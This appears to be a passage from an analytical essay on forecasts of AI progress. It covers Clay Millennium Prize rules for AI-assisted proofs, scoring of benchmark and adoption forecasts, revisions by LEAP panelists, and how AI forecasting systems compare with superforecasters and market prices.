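If Clay reports a solution, five specialists will vote on the AI's contribution. On the Riemann hypothesis, nobody can doubt that AI helped. The vote may still be difficult, because a majority has to agree that the AI's part "likely could not have been produced without the AI". The rule sets no time limit, so a specialist who thinks mathematicians would have found the proof by 2100 could honestly vote against. On Navier–Stokes, the panel would also have to decide which part was the AI's. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper names OpenAI as its author but credits mathematicians and AI models working together.

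The larger obstacle is that the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* requires a two-year wait after a proof is published. On a strict reading, this already settles the 2027 question as "No". If a journal publishes one of the proofs in mid-2027, Clay could act from mid-2029, 18 months before the 2030 deadline. If Clay takes as long as it did over the Poincaré conjecture, the announcement will come in about 2034. The 2030 question could therefore go either way, and the 2040 question will very probably resolve "Yes".

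The panelists' scores for 2030 now depend mostly on how fast Clay works:

| Forecast for 2030 | Brier loss if Clay reports a solution in time | Brier loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (lower quartile) | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 20% (median) | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50% (upper quartile) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The panelists' written reasons show what they understood about AI better than their scores do. Panelists gave low forecasts for two different reasons. Many cited the two-year rule, and events have not contradicted them. Others argued that current AI systems could not produce the conceptual breakthroughs required, that mathematics olympiads were a different kind of challenge, or that the field would need entirely new architectures. One quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. The events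 of 2026 are strong evidence against this second group's reasoning, even if their forecasts score very well because Clay moves slowly.

Panelists with high forecasts often relied on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. The press later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes, which a rival company solved 20 months after the statement. Dan Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that the statement was the biggest influence on his forecast of 40% for 2030, and he suspected that some other panelists had never seen it.

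Forecasters on the website Metaculus also expected a longer wait. In late 2025, their median date for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059, though only 21 people had answered. A group of 61 expected the next solution to any of the problems in 2031, with a middle range from late 2028 to early 2036. The Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is harder to satisfy, because it requires an AI to work alone and a journal to publish the proof. Its median was December 2035.

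A single event can shift a reader's confidence in forecasters, though it can't show that their probability was wrong, because unlikely events sometimes happen. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year at only 5%, according to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Suppose a reader thought the true chance was equally likely to be 5% or 20%. The event is four times as likely if the chance was 20%, so the reader should now be 80% sure of that figure. A reader who was 90% sure of the forecasters' figure beforehand should still be about 69% sure of it. The two solutions in one autumn don't double the evidence, because the same advance in AI probably led to both.

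### Counting the misses

The count below includes only questions with a fixed date that has passed, and it counts each benchmark once even if two groups forecast it. It leaves out forecasts for later dates, even those that progress has already exceeded, because including them would make underestimates look too common. A forecast for 2030 can turn out to be too low at any time, as happened with LiveCodeBench Pro, but nobody can know it was too high until 2030.

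| Subject | Outcome above the median forecast | Outcome below it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on ten AI benchmarks | 8 | 2 |
| AI revenue, use at work and public concern | 2 | 1 |

AI did worse than forecasters expected on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and the tampered images in Steinhardt's contest. If each median had an even chance of being too low, at least eight out of ten would be too low about 5% of the time. The evidence of bias is weaker than that, because one surge in AI's abilities can raise many scores at once, and because the AI Digest's medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact.

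Errors in adoption forecasts are less consistent in direction. Revenue was nearly twice the forecast, but public concern was less than a third of its forecast. LEAP's experts underestimated the share of work hours assisted by AI, largely because the organizers showed them an outdated baseline. Their forecast of the self-driving share of taxi trips for 2027 is almost certainly too high. Similarly, the tournament's forecasters expected progress on hydrogen and carbon capture sooner than it came. All three technologies depend on building and running a lot of expensive equipment, but three examples from different fields can only suggest a pattern.

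Very few outcomes are available to test the experts' ranges. For the end of 2025, LEAP has results on FrontierMath and work hours. Both outcomes were above the middle half of the experts' central forecasts but just inside the median expert's own 25% to 75% range. Well-judged 25% to 75% ranges should contain about half of all outcomes, but forecasters of almost any skill could get two out of two. With 25 independent questions, the share of outcomes inside the ranges would have a standard error of 10 percentage points, about enough to distinguish ranges that contain half of outcomes from ranges that contain 30%. AI questions aren't independent, so LEAP will need many more than 25.

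Some forecasts cannot be scored simply as right or wrong. Cotra also made ten qualitative predictions for 2026, including that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra describes first deciding that this prediction had clearly failed, then looking more closely and finding the answer more ambiguous.

Researchers disagree about what the lean in the benchmark forecasts means. Astral Codex Ten describes two views that Alexander heard from forecasting specialists. One is that good forecasters sometimes miss, and that because AI's abilities rise together, the errors from 2022 to 2026 amount to one big miss that may not recur. The other is that the usual method of adjusting historical rates slightly works badly for AI, and that reasoning from broad ideas, such as the steady gains from larger models, has done better.

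The sequence of contests slightly favors the second view. Forecasters underestimated AI in 2021, 2022 and 2025, even though the later groups could have learned from the earlier results. A single piece of bad luck would not explain the repeated error. But expecting fast progress does not guarantee accuracy either, since the AI Digest's respondents, who did expect it, overestimated both SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern.

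### What panelists changed when asked again

So far LEAP's organizers have repeated one question, about AI's place in 2040 on the ten-level scale of technologies. The experts' and superforecasters' averages both rose between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports each person's most likely level:

| Group | Most likely level | Wave 1 | Wave 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
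| Experts | Technology of the century (level 8) | 38% | 53% |
| Superforecasters | Technology of the decade (level 7) | 38%, the most common choice | No longer the most common |
| Superforecasters | Technology of the century (level 8) | Less common than level 7 | 43%, the most common choice |

The spread of answers narrowed. More than half of the experts now pick the same level as the most likely, and the gap between the experts' average and the superforecasters' fell from 0.36 of a level to 0.17, because the superforecasters changed their forecasts more than the experts did. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, so the gap between experts and the public widened. Closer agreement doesn't necessarily make the forecasts more accurate, since everyone had seen the same nine months of news.

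Forecasters who use all their information should be as likely to revise downward as upward, because if they could predict that next year's forecast would be higher, they should raise it today. A long run of upward revisions would therefore show that panelists learn too slowly. Repeating a question once can't establish this, but it gives later waves a baseline. The organizers would learn more by repeating questions that the panel has already gotten wrong, such as the benchmark forecasts for 2030.

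### When the forecasters are machines

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines several models' answers. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

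The panel had not expected AI to match superforecasters this soon. In Wave 5, a few months earlier, the median superforecaster expected AI to pass superforecasters by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Parity is a lower bar than passing, but a simple trend projection had come closer. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended past improvement in a straight line and projected parity in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Extending the trend had also done well in the 2022 tournament.

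The comparison found no clear difference between Cassi and the superforecasters, but the evidence is thin. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 41% of the time. The human forecasts all date from 2024, and the institute warns that comparing them with newer forecasts on different questions becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas research suggests that teams are more accurate. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which reviews four quarterly contests run by Metaculus, finds that professional forecasters are still ahead of AI systems, though the systems beat the public.

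Market questions raise another difficulty, because the forecasters see the market's price before they answer. Good Judgment points out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what someone would score by handing in the price unchanged. On the scale that ForecastBench uses, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always answers 50% scores 50:

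| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The institute's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the baseline models did little better than always forecasting 50%. Even when they were given the price, they did worse than if they had copied it. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the price, and none scored significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters also saw the prices, so comparing them with Cassi's system is fairer than it first appears, but for most of the other systems a respectable score mainly reflects the market price.

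Agreement among AI models is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters, because models that have learned from much the same text and read the same news tend to make the same mistakes. If six models share 90% of the variance in their errors, their average forecast is only about as accurate as that of 1.1 independent forecasters. Nobody has measured the true figure for questions about AI's future, but *Will an LLM solve any Millennium Math problem before 2035?*, from the AI company Opper, illustrates the problem. All six models in its vote answered "No", and one cited the decades for which the problems had resisted mathematicians. A mathematician working with Claude has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, less than a decade before that deadline, so the vote can be right only if the human contribution disqualifies the proof.

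AI models that make forecasts seem to underestimate AI, as human forecasters do. Both gave a 5% chance that a Millennium Prize Problem would be solved in 2026, but their agreement is weak confirmation because models are trained on what people write and look up what people predict. Telling a model to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't solve the problem. Specialists at the institute told Alexander that the model then raises all its estimates about AI without working out what would follow from the assumption.

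The Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard of catastrophic risks relies on a group of AI models. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models forecast every week, and each does its own searches and reading. Separate research should make their errors somewhat less alike, though the models still have similar training and use the same internet. Each model also submits a short explanation and a list of its main sources, so when the models agree, readers can check how many relied on the same pages.
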